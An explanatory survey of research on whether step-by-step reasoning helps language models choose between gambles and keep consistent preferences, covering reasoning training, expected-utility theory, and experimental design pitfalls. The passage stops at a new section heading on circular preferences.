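# Whether step-by-step reasoning improves language model decisions under uncertainty

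## What reasoning is and what makes a decision better

Large language models are programs that write text one piece at a time. People use them to answer questions and, increasingly, to make choices, such as which supplier's bid to accept or whether a patient needs another test. Many models now write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This greatly improves accuracy in mathematics and programming. Decisions that depend partly on chance are harder to judge, because luck can make a sound choice turn out badly or a foolish one turn out well. Determining whether reasoning improves these decisions therefore requires a definition of "better" as well as evidence.

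### How written text adds computation

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer takes its input as tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a fixed stack of layers. It uses the numbers at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token. It then picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the process on the longer text. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes chain of thought as a use of this loop in which the model generates intermediate tokens that become part of the input for everything it generates afterwards.

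A language model has a fixed number of layers, so when it must answer in the next token, it can take only as many sequential steps as those layers provide, however hard the question is. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a bound in which the network's depth caps the number of serial computations without intermediate text, and writing T steps raises that cap to T. The next pass can read each token the model has written, so the tokens act as what *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) calls "a kind of recurrent state".

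How much a chain adds depends on its length. For a question n tokens long, Merrill and Sabharwal found that a chain growing only with the logarithm of n adds little, while one growing in proportion to n adds power on problems that need many sequential steps. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that, under an idealised version of the network's arithmetic, transformers whose chains may grow as any polynomial in n can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. Polynomial time is the usual theoretical standard for a feasible computation. Known results show that transformers without a chain can solve only problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve. Theorists believe this is a smaller class, though as of August 2026 nobody had proved it.

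These theorems concern what some transformer could compute with suitable weights (the numbers a network learns in training). Calculating a gamble's average payoff means multiplying a few pairs of numbers and adding the results, which fixed-depth circuits can do. So there is no theoretical reason why a model should need written steps for it, though a particular model may never have learned to do it without them. The serial limit is more likely to matter for a plan in which each move depends on how the last one turned out. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reviews designs that take extra steps without writing any words, by repeating computation in the network's hidden numbers.

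### How models learn to reason at length

At first, researchers got chains of thought by adding a line such as "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. Reasoning models write long chains without such a line because they are trained to. The best-documented examples are DeepSeek-R1 and its predecessor, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, both from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe how they made R1-Zero from a model that had only been trained to predict text. They gave the model questions in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program could check, and had it write 16 responses to each. A response earned reward for a correct final answer and for following a set format. The content of the reasoning did not affect the reward. The algorithm then subtracted the group's average reward from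 each response's reward, divided the result by the group's standard deviation, and adjusted the model to make above-average responses more likely. Ignoring format, if 4 of the 16 responses are correct, each correct one scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. During training, the reasoning grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens, although nobody had asked for longer responses, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

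The reward does not depend on how sure the model was. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, point out that a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and an abstention gets the same as an error. If a model has a 30% chance of being right, guessing scores 0.3 on average and abstaining scores 0, so training favours the guess. They instead have the model state its confidence along with its answer, and subtract from the reward the squared difference between that confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). The same model then averages 0.09 if it reports 30% confidence and −0.33 if it reports 95%.

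They tried both rewards on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. On the kind of question used in training, the right-or-wrong reward reduced the error from 0.53 to 0.37. On six other question sets, it raised the error from 0.40 to 0.46, while the reward with the confidence term lowered it to 0.21. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports a similar drift in Qwen3-8B, whose average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 under correctness-only training, even when its answers were wrong. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, September 2026) still called training on checkable correctness the standard recipe. All this evidence comes from small models. Outsiders know much less about the large commercial ones, whose developers mostly keep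 their training methods private.

Correctness checks also work poorly for gambles. The better side of a bet can lose, so a reward based on the outcome would sometimes punish good choices, and a reward based on the average payoff requires knowing the odds. Guo and colleagues list tasks without a reliable reward signal as an open problem. Reasoning models may still handle chance well, since practice at careful arithmetic could carry over, but their training doesn't guarantee it.

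### Expected value, expected utility and risk

A decision under uncertainty is a choice among options when the chooser cannot know which outcome will follow. Sometimes the odds are given in the question, but often the chooser has to work them out from evidence. The standard tool for that is Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability when new information arrives.

The expected value of an option is its average payoff, with each outcome weighted by its probability. A gamble with a 70% chance of paying $100 and a 30% chance of paying nothing has an expected value of 0.7 × $100 + 0.3 × $0 = $70. The average payoff over many such gambles would be close to $70, although each one pays either $100 or nothing.

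Expected utility is the same average, but of how much each outcome is worth to the chooser. Suppose that worth grows as the square root of the money, so that the hundredth dollar matters less than the first. A sure $60 is then worth √60, about 7.75, and the gamble is worth 0.7 × √100 = 7. This chooser takes the $60, although the gamble pays $10 more on average, and would take any sure sum above $49 over the gamble. Economists call this risk aversion.

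How much caution makes sense depends on what else the chooser has. If the same person has $1,000 in savings and we apply the square root to total wealth, the sure $60 now comes to 32.56 and the gamble to 32.70, so the gamble is the better choice. This is a reason to judge small-stakes choices by expected value, and to be suspicious when someone explains away a poor one as risk aversion. When a language model chooses for somebody, the right amount of caution depends on that person's circumstances.

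### Agreeing with oneself and getting results

One might want two different things from a decision-maker. The first is internal consistency, which means that its choices and judgements agree with one another, whatever their results. The second is consequence tracking, which means that its choices change with the odds and payoffs in the direction that yields better results.

Consider a chooser that always takes the safest option. Between a sure $60 and a 70% chance of $100 it takes the $60, and it does so every time, whatever the wording of the offer and whichever option comes first. It never contradicts itself. It also gives up $10 on average at each choice, or $1,000 over a hundred of them. From this one offer nobody could tell it apart from the square-root chooser without savings, who takes the $60 too. Varying the odds separates them:

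| Chance of $100 (instead of a sure $60) | Expected value of the gamble | Chooser who goes by expected value | Square-root chooser | Always-safest chooser | Average loss of the always-safest chooser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $50 | sure $60 | sure $60 | sure $60 | none |
| 70% | $70 | gamble | sure $60 | sure $60 | $10 |
| 80% | $80 | gamble | gamble | sure $60 | $20 |
| 95% | $95 | gamble | gamble | sure $60 | $35 |

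The square-root chooser is cautious but switches to the gamble once the chance of winning passes about 77%. The always-safest chooser never switches, and would take a sure $1 over a 99% chance of $100. How often a model picks the safe option is therefore little evidence of whether it tracks consequences. To test that, researchers have to vary the odds or the payoffs and observe how the model's choices change.

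A chooser who always takes the option with the highest expected value will also be consistent, except possibly when options tie, because expected values rank the options in a single order. But consistency doesn't guarantee good results. Even the axioms of rational choice, a short list of consistency rules from which expected utility follows, don't specify what the outcomes are worth, so a chooser can satisfy all of them and still pursue the wrong things.

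Psychologists made a similar distinction long before language models. Kenneth Hammond separated coherence criteria of rationality from correspondence criteria, as Polonioli (2015) recounts in *The uses and abuses of the coherence–correspondence distinction*. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, define coherence as internal consistency under the rules of logic and probability, and correspondence as the fit between behaviour and the world, for instance how accurate, healthy or rich people end up. One of their examples is the belief that HIV is 99% likely not to be the cause of AIDS and 1% likely to be. This belief is coherent because the probabilities add up to 100%. They cite an estimate that a similar belief in the South African government led to some 330,000 deaths because treatment came too late. Someone who put the probabilities at 99.9% for HIV and 1% against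 would be incoherent, because they add up to 100.9%, but would be far closer to the truth.

Incoherent preferences can also cost almost nothing. Arkes and colleagues discuss a pair of bets. The first gives a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1. The second gives an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50. Many people choose the first bet but put a higher price on the second. These preferences contradict each other, but the bets' expected values are $3.86 and $3.85, so choosing the worse one costs only about a cent on average. People lose more when somebody exploits the contradiction by selling them the second bet at their high price, swapping it for the first, and then buying the first back for less.

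Arkes and colleagues reviewed 107 articles on such "money pumps" and found no demonstration of anyone being continually exploited in this way. Of 1,036 articles on procedural invariance and preference reversals, only four tested whether the reversals cost people anything. In those four, the reversals or their costs fell substantially once people began to lose money. In one, the reversal rate fell from 33% to below 5% after nine rounds. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016), who measured the consistency and accuracy of people's beliefs separately, likewise found no evidence that inconsistent beliefs led to economic loss. These findings are mostly an absence of evidence of harm. The evidence that reversals or their costs decline depends on people learning from their losses, and it may not apply to a language model that answers each question in a new conversation, with no earlier losses to learn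 from.

The decision analysts J. S. Hammond (a different Hammond), Keeney and Raiffa, whom Arkes and colleagues quote, object that judging a decision by how things turned out is a mistake. They are right about a single result, which can depend on luck. Someone who takes the 70% gamble and gets nothing has not chosen badly. But the objection doesn't apply to expected payoffs or averages over many choices, which are what consequence tracking requires.

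### Three ways to test for an effect of reasoning

The easiest experiment is to ask one model the same questions twice, once telling it to reason step by step and once telling it to give only the answer. The weights stay the same, so any difference must come from the prompt and from what the model writes in response. This measures the effect of reasoning only if the model doesn't reason when told to give only the answer, and many current models reason anyway.

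Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*. They examined 20 published comparisons and found that 16 did nothing to stop the model from writing out its reasoning in the "direct" condition. They then tested 29 open models of up to 35 billion parameters on three benchmarks of mathematics, logic and language. In one condition the models reasoned step by step, and in another they were asked for the final answer only. In the third, the researchers forced an answer by writing the opening of the reply and cutting the model off after 16 more tokens. When asked for the answer only, models ran past 16 tokens on 43% of questions in each of the two mathematics benchmarks and 32% in the third, with individual models ranging from 0% to 100% on grade-school mathematics. A long answer does not necessarily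 contain reasoning, but on competition mathematics about two thirds of them included a real step toward the solution. Those long answers were right 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% for forced answers to the same questions and 46.9% with full reasoning.

The distortion was largest for Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship from Alibaba and the most accurate of the tested models on mathematics, which ran with its reasoning mode switched off. On competition problems, step-by-step prompting improved its score by 2.7 points over requested direct answers and by 16.0 points over forced ones. It had responded at length to 79% of the requests for a direct answer. If those responses already contained the benefit of step-by-step reasoning, the expected gain over requested answers would be 21% of 16.0, or 3.4 points, close to the 2.7 observed. Across the open models, switching between requested and forced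 answers changed which model gained more in about one in five pairs.

A study that finds no effect from prompting for reasoning may therefore have compared two conditions in which the model reasoned. Ariel and colleagues did not test gambles, so the size of this problem for decisions is unknown. It may be smaller for simple choices. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) found visible reasoning in 99.9% of open-ended answers from DeepSeek-V4-Flash with its thinking disabled. Across models, however, such reasoning was most common on open-ended questions, less common on multiple choice, and least common on yes-or-no questions. If the pattern holds for gambles, asking a model to pick one of two would produce less unrequested reasoning than asking it to name a price. Researchers can try to prevent such reasoning by starting the model's reply and cutting it short, but this can change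 how it answers for reasons unrelated to reasoning.

Some of the strongest models can no longer be tested with reasoning turned off. Amazon Web Services' documentation page *Adaptive thinking* states that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 return an error if a request tries to disable thinking, while Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 accept such requests. Prompting a model not to think doesn't work reliably either. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, an instruction to answer directly did not stop Claude Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort and above.

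That leaves the effort setting, which researchers can vary while keeping the model and the question fixed. Varying it can show whether more reasoning changes decisions, and whether the change is steady or reverses at some point. It cannot show what the model would do with no reasoning if the lowest setting still permits some. The setting may affect more than reasoning. According to Anthropic's documentation for the older Claude Opus 4.5, effort affects every token in a response, including the text of the answer and any calls to outside tools, so a model at high effort might decide better because it looked something up. Researchers need to change the setting themselves rather than sort a model's responses by length at a single setting. Models tend to write more on harder questions, so sorting by length will make long reasoning look harmful when the difficulty of the questions explains the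 worse decisions.

The remaining design compares two models, usually a reasoning model and a conversational model from the same developer. It comes closest to the practical question of which one to use, and it includes effects of reasoning training that appear even when the chain of reasoning is short. But the two models usually differ in many other ways. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* how DeepSeek trained R1. Using material produced by earlier rounds of training, the company trained the base model of DeepSeek-V3 on about 600,000 examples of reasoning and 200,000 of other kinds, then trained it further for reasoning, helpfulness and safety. According to figures from Guo and colleagues, that last round barely changed the model's mathematics scores but raised its score on AlpacaEval, a test of which answers users would prefer, from 62.1 to 87.6.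 Any of this training could change how willing a model is to take risks. If R1 takes more good gambles than V3, the written reasoning is one possible explanation among several, and isolating its effect requires a further test within R1, with the reasoning shortened or cut off.

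## Choosing between gambles

A choice between two gambles with stated odds is among the simplest decisions under uncertainty. The chooser has nothing to estimate, and researchers can calculate which option pays more on average. They can also compare models' choices with the human answers psychologists have collected for decades. The most direct comparison of reasoning and conversational models on gambles is *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026). In that study, reasoning models chose almost exactly as an expected-value maximiser would, and conversational models often didn't. The study used only three pairs of gambles, which makes it harder to tell what the reasoning models do differently or how far the result extends.

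### Prospect theory and the early tests

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 to describe how people's choices depart from expected utility. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from where they stand now, and each further dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before. Losses matter more than gains of the same size. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) uses as a benchmark a classic estimate that they matter 2.25 times as much. Someone with that degree of loss aversion would refuse an even chance of winning $20 or losing $10, although the bet gains $5 on average. People also overweight small probabilities, which helps explain why the same person may buy both lottery tickets and insurance.

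The first researchers to test language models on gambles mostly looked for these human patterns. Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave over 13,000 gambles to four sizes of GPT-3. Only the largest chose better than chance, and it still did worse than people. It showed three of the six biases tested, including a preference for sure payoffs over gambles worth slightly more on average. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs under Uncertain Context*, gave GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Pro lists of lottery choices and recorded where each model switched from one option to the other. All three behaved broadly like people, showing risk aversion, loss aversion and too much weight on small probabilities, though to different degrees.

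Newer and larger models did not consistently come closer to expected utility. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, put six classic questions about preferences to models from 2023 and 2024. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer, which violates expected utility, to one of them. The newer Claude 3 Haiku did so on three and the larger Claude 3 Opus on four. If reasoning models give such answers less often, general progress in language models is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

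### Three pairs of gambles, asked 324 ways

Ge and colleagues built all their tests from three pairs of options. Each pair had one version with gains and another with losses of the same size. Changing gains to losses reverses which option is better on average.

| Pair | Option A | Option B | Expected value of A | Expected value of B | Better option for gains | Better option for losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
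| 1 | 33% chance of $100 | 34% chance of $96 | $33.00 | $32.64 | A | B |
| 2 | 80% chance of $5,000 | $3,500 for certain | $4,000 | $3,500 | A | B |
| 3 | 10% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $4 | $0.70 | $0.80 | B | A |

Some questions stated the odds. Others instead gave a history of 20 or 100 payoffs, which the researchers had drawn at random using the same odds. The researchers also swapped the order of the options, and asked for the letter of the choice alone, with a one-sentence explanation, or with a brief mathematical explanation. These variations gave 324 questions, and each model answered every question ten times.

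The 20 models were seven from major developers, seven open models, and six intermediate versions of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, saved at different stages of training. All are older than the strongest models of late 2026. The researchers also paid 360 people in the United States an average of $24 an hour to choose between the same gambles.

For each question, Ge and colleagues recorded how often a model chose a given option, then correlated those rates with the choices of a hypothetical agent that always maximises expected value. A correlation of 1 means the model's choices shift exactly where the agent's do, and 0 means they are unrelated. The three reasoning models, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, scored between 0.86 and 1. The other four, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-Chat and Claude Haiku 4.5, all scored below 0.5. People scored 0.14, probably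 because the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value. No model closely matched the human group either, though Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, with a correlation of 0.42.

These correlations measure how often choices agree, regardless of what the disagreements cost. Choosing the 34% chance of $96 in the first pair gives up 36 cents on average, while taking the sure $3,500 in the second gives up $500, and each counts as one miss. A model with a low score isn't following expected value, but it could have lost very little money. Binz and Schulz had avoided this problem by scoring GPT-3 on regret, the average payoff it gave up.

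Several of the open models come in both reasoning and conversational versions, which allows closer comparisons. The reasoning versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-30B and Olmo 3 7B all came closer to expected value than their conversational versions. For Qwen2.5-7B, the reasoning version is a model tuned for mathematics. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones of the same type, but size mattered less than the type of training. For example, the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B was closer to both the maximiser and people than Gemini 2.5 Flash was. Ge and colleagues conclude that training in mathematical reasoning is a key difference.

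The way Olmo 3 was trained complicates that conclusion. Its developers started the 7B conversational model from an early version of the reasoning model, which already chose almost perfectly by expected value when the odds were stated. The conversational model lost some of that ability. Either the later training overwrote what the model had learned, or the good choices had depended on writing out the reasoning, which the conversational model no longer did at length. Ge and colleagues didn't test the reasoning models with their reasoning cut off, so their comparison can't separate the effects of training from those of the written reasoning.

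### When the odds have to be read from a history

People choose differently when they learn odds from experience than when they read them, a difference psychologists call the description–experience gap. Kahneman and Tversky's participants, who read the odds, gave rare events too much weight. People who learn about options by trying them tend to behave as if rare events were less likely than they are, according to research reviewed in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025).

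Ge and colleagues tested a simpler, related effect, which they call the description–history gap. The model reads a list of past payoffs for each option instead of trying the options itself. For the second pair, one list might contain 5,000 sixteen times and 0 four times, and the other 3,500 twenty times. All seven major models moved away from expected value when histories replaced stated odds. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 moved only slightly and Gemini 2.5 Pro somewhat more, while the conversational models moved a long way. Open reasoning models also had large gaps, although the 30B and 32B models did better than the 7B ones.

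The models also became more like people, but part of the convergence came from the people, who moved in the opposite direction, closer to expected value. This makes the convergence weaker evidence of human-like thinking in the models.

Histories are harder because they require more arithmetic, whatever the chooser's attitude to risk. With stated odds, the chooser multiplies two numbers for each option. With a history, it must first count or add up the payoffs, and a conversational model that has to answer with a single letter can't write out this working. The histories are unlikely to be too long for the models, because even 100 outcomes fill only a small part of the text these models can take in, and the conversational models among the seven were closer to expected value with 100 outcomes than with 20.

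Luck also has a large effect on short histories. In the first pair, 20 random draws would give the option with the lower expected value the higher average a little under half the time. A chooser who went by the history would then pick the worse option despite reading the evidence correctly. Since the reasoning models matched the maximiser so closely, the maximiser must also have been using the averages in the histories. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can summarise the evidence it is given, but not whether it allows for how limited that evidence is.

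### Asking for an explanation

Most models made choices closer to expected value when asked for a one-sentence explanation than when asked for none, but asking for a mathematical explanation often undid some or all of the gain. This pattern was common among conversational models, though Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse with either kind of explanation. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, the 7B reasoning version of Olmo 3 and the mathematical version of Qwen2.5-7B barely changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved like the conversational models, and two larger open reasoning models changed only when asked for a mathematical explanation.

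These results are only weak evidence that a little reasoning helps and more of it hurts, because the models may have chosen before they explained. The prompts called for the letter "plus" an explanation, which encourages a model to write the letter first. If it did, the explanation can't have influenced the choice, and the request for one must have done so, perhaps because such a prompt resembles text in which people choose carefully. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate explaining before choosing from explaining afterwards. They suggest that conversational models lack training in mathematical reasoning, so they respond to the mathematical prompt by writing more without choosing better. Measuring the effect of chain of thought would require repeating the test with the order fixed.

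### Better valuation or steadier choices

A model could follow expected value more closely because it values the gambles better, or because it acts on the same values more reliably. To separate these, Ge and colleagues fitted a version of prospect theory to each model's choices. It has three steps:

- A gain of x is worth x^σ, and a loss of the same size is worth −(x^σ). If σ is 1, worth is proportional to money. Below 1, large gains count for less than their size and the chooser is risk-averse over gains. Above 1, it seeks risk.
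- A probability p gets the weight w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ). If γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. Below 1, small probabilities count for too much.
- A gamble that pays x with probability p and otherwise nothing has the utility u = w(p) × x^σ. The chance of choosing option A over option B is 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(A) − u(B)))), where β measures how deterministic the chooser is.

In the second pair, with the payoffs divided by 5,000 to keep the numbers small and σ and γ both set to 1, the gamble is worth 0.8 and the sure payment 0.7. A chooser with a β of 10 takes the gamble 73% of the time. With a β of 100 it almost always takes the gamble, and with a β of 0.01 it does so about half the time. Ge and colleagues estimated β separately for gains and losses and limited it to between 0.01 and 1,000.

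| Chooser | σ, stated odds | γ, stated odds | β for gains / losses, stated odds | σ, histories | γ, histories | β for gains / losses, histories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 1000 / 802 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 460 / 1000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 832 / 711 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1000 / 346 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.81 | 0.84 | 815 / 857 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 147 / 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 221 / 244 | 1.07 | 0.98 | 4.81 / 23 |
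| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.86 | 0.82 | 181 / 149 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 11 / 0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.93 | 0.89 | 27 / 42 | 1.57 | 0.82 | 2.61 / 14 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.79 | 2.17 | 205 / 0.01 | 1.53 | 0.74 | 0.01 / 39 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 96 / 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 7 / 7 |

When the odds are stated, reasoning models, people and every conversational model except GPT-4.1 have similar values of σ and γ but differ widely in β. Ge and colleagues infer that these choosers have similar attitudes to risk and differ mainly in how deterministically they act on those attitudes. If so, reasoning makes a model's choices more consistent without much changing how it values the gambles.

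The parameters are not estimated precisely enough to support this. GPT-5.1 and the human group have the same σ, and their values of γ differ by only 0.02. But in the formula for the second pair, GPT-5.1's values make the gamble worth about 0.5% more than the sure $3,500, while the human values make it worth about 0.8% less, so nearly identical parameters can describe opposite preferences.

Very different parameters can describe the same choices. The published 95% interval for GPT-5.1's σ, 1.28 to 1.35, excludes the human estimate of 0.87. Yet a σ of 0.87 with a γ of 0.81 yields the expected-value choice in all three pairs, and so does a σ of 1.33 with a γ of 1.16, although the first σ describes mild risk aversion and the second risk seeking. When Ge and colleagues used a more conventional version of the formula, the human σ fell from 0.87 to 0.04, which would be extreme risk aversion, but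 the average squared error stayed the same. They caution against taking the estimates as precise.

A low β doesn't have to mean random choice, either. For people, it partly reflects disagreement. The researchers pooled 360 individuals, so if 60% of them firmly prefer one option, the formula treats the group as one person who chooses inconsistently. For conversational models, it partly reflects the order of the options. A model that always picks the first option is completely predictable, but it would appear to choose at random because the formula doesn't include order. This seems to be part of what happened, since conversational models mostly gave the same answer when asked an identical question repeatedly, but often changed it when the options were swapped.

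The histories provide a better test because each random list has slightly different frequencies, which gives the fit more varied data. There the reasoning models' σ and γ are all within 0.02 of 1, the values of an expected-value maximiser, with much narrower intervals. Among the conversational models, σ ranges from 0.83 to 1.57. The formula fits those models poorly, so their exact values mean little, but their choices clearly don't reflect the same valuation with added noise. Reasoning models probably work out an average and act on it, which improves both their valuation and their consistency, while conversational models respond partly to the payoffs and partly to how the question is laid out.

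### Would other gambles give the same result?

Ge and colleagues still found the split between reasoning and conversational models when they simulated 1,000 new datasets from the observed choice rates and when they tried three different openings to the prompt. Neither check adds any gambles, however. The comparison with stated odds uses only six choices, and a model could get all six right with a rule that fails on other gambles.

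Other experiments have found that some models choose between gambles largely according to expected value. Marks and Vollberg offered models even-odds gambles against sure amounts, with stakes between £0.20 and £12. GPT-5.2, GPT-5-nano, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.5 took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it had the higher expected value, and at most 10% of the time when it had the lower. Older conversational models did far worse. GPT-4o-mini, for example, took more than half of the unfavourable gambles. The study concerned how models rate feelings about money, and it doesn't isolate reasoning as the cause of the difference. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026), covered mainly in the next section, found similarly close tracking of expected value in a small model that reasoned through 320 generated gambles.

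Models may also have seen the questions in training. Binz and Schulz warned in 2022 that GPT-3's training data probably included the famous experiments, and showed that small changes to a question could lead it to answer wrongly. When they reversed the order of the cards in a well-known logic puzzle, GPT-3 switched from the right answer to a wrong one. The problem persists. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that rewording questions from MMLU, a widely used exam-style test, lowered the accuracy of six models by 7 points on average.

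Ge and colleagues deliberately made their gambles similar to classic ones without copying them, but the resemblance is close. Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper includes a choice between a 33% chance of 2,500 and a 34% chance of 2,400. Dividing both prizes by 25 gives exactly the first pair. A model might well recognise this, though it is unclear how that would affect its choice. Textbooks report both what most people choose and what the calculation recommends, and for the second pair these differ, so recognition could produce human-like choices as easily as rational ones. The generated gambles are again the best answer to this concern, because a model is unlikely to have memorised their answers. But a model could still recognise such questions as tests of rationality and calculate for that reason. Ruling that out would require decisions that don't look like gambles.

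The researchers also capped each response at 1,024 tokens and discarded any that contained no valid choice. Reasoning models can write at length about simple choices. In one example from Tak and colleagues, a small model wrote over 300 words about whether to take $20 or $30. If longer responses hit the limit more often, the remaining answers would come disproportionately from trials the model found easy, and its choices would look more consistent than they are. This probably had little effect on most questions, since Ge and colleagues report about 20 valid trials per condition, which is what ten repetitions in each of two option orders would give if few answers were lost. The limit is a more serious concern for histories of 100 payoffs, where a model could use many of its tokens copying out the list to count it.

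### Whether expected value is the right yardstick

Someone who maximises expected value is indifferent to risk, and most people have good reasons not to be. The oldest argument against maximising expected value is the St Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 for heads on the first toss and doubles with every further toss. There is a 1/2 chance of $2, a 1/4 chance of $4, a 1/8 chance of $8 and so on, so each possibility adds $1 to the expected value, and the total is infinite. But hardly anyone would pay much to play. Someone who values every doubling of the prize equally would trade the game for a sure $4. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) tests models on this game because its expected value is so far from what people bid.

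The expected value is infinite only if the bank can pay any prize. If the bank has about $1 million, the expected value is $21. The same preference for doublings matters much more in Ge and colleagues' second pair. Someone who values each doubling of their total wealth equally, and has less than about $2,300, should take the sure $3,500 over a gamble that pays $500 more on average. Recommending the sure payment to that person would be good advice, but it would count as an error in the correlation. Marks and Vollberg note more generally that an AI system maximising average returns will take risks its users find unacceptable.

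Caution also lowers a model's score on another of Ge and colleagues' measures. They count a model as consistent across gains and losses if its choice reverses when winnings become losses. A cautious chooser might take the sure $3,500 over the gamble and also accept a sure loss of $3,500 to avoid an 80% chance of losing $5,000. That chooser would get the lowest possible score on this pair, while one who took the sure gain but gambled to avoid the sure loss, as prospect theory predicts, would get a perfect score. This may be why people looked surprisingly consistent, much more like reasoning models than conversational ones.

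Risk aversion does not justify the conversational models' choices. In the first and third pairs, the stakes are so small that anyone with even modest savings should go by expected value. More importantly, conversational models often changed their choice because the options had swapped places, which no attitude to risk makes sensible. Reasoning models almost never did this. Marks and Vollberg found a more reasonable kind of caution. When the gamble and the sure amount had the same expected value, most models took the sure amount, which costs nothing on average. But the models in these experiments were mostly not told whose money was at stake or what else that person had, so the results cannot show whether a reasoning model would adjust its caution for someone who needed the sure payment.

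Reasoning models may also be steady only when they have something to calculate. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, asked 12 models to choose between a standard and a premium version of everyday products. A few words of context, such as whether the purchase was a treat or an ordinary one, more than doubled the average model's rate of choosing the premium version. Letting four Qwen 3 models reason for up to 4,096 tokens didn't reliably reduce the effect and sometimes increased it. Some of the contexts could reasonably matter, since a buyer who mentions a treat may want something nicer. Paying with a gift card instead of a bank account should matter less, since the buyer keeps any unspent balance, but it still raised the rate of premium choices by 36%. Price and quality have no common unit, so a reasoning model has no average to compute and must decide how much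 quality is worth.

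## Consistency of preferences across questions

Researchers can give a model a pair of gambles and check whether it takes the one that pays more. They can also ask it several related questions and check whether its answers are consistent. The second test doesn't require a view on how cautious the model should be, and it works for questions without a correct answer, such as moral dilemmas. Reasoning makes models more consistent in most of these experiments, but a conversational model from 2023 already got near-perfect scores on one of the standard tests.

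### Four axioms of rational choice

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a decision-maker whose preferences obey four rules, or axioms, acts as if maximising expected utility. Tak and colleagues wrote questions to test each axiom, which a model had to answer with "A", "B" or "Indifferent".

- Completeness: for any two options, the chooser prefers one or is indifferent. A model that prefers $105 tomorrow to $100 today should still do so when the options swap places. The researchers counted a refusal to compare, or an answer that changed with the order, as a violation.
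- Transitivity: preferences don't go round in a circle. Suppose a model judges a lie that saves a life better than staying silent, and staying silent better than a truth that costs a life. It should then judge the lie better than the truth.
- Continuity: some mixture of a better and a worse outcome is exactly as good as one in between. A gamble between $30 and $10 beats a sure $20 when the $30 is nearly certain and loses to it when the $30 is very unlikely. As the researchers raised the chance of $30 from 0% to 100% in steps of 5, the model should have switched once.
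- Independence: adding the same chance of the same outcome to both options doesn't change which is better. Someone who prefers $30 to $20 should prefer a 67% chance of $30 to a 67% chance of $20 if the other 33% brings $10 either way.

People often violate independence. In 1979, most of Kahneman and Tversky's participants preferred a sure 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80% chance of 4,000. Most also preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second choice is the first with both chances of winning divided by four, so independence requires the same preference in both.

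The example from Tak and colleagues is much easier, because the option with the $30 always pays at least as much as the other. In their continuity and independence questions, they also told the model to maximise its monetary gain. A model could pass both tests by comparing average payoffs, whatever its own preferences, so a higher score may partly reflect better arithmetic.

### How a trader exploits a circular preference

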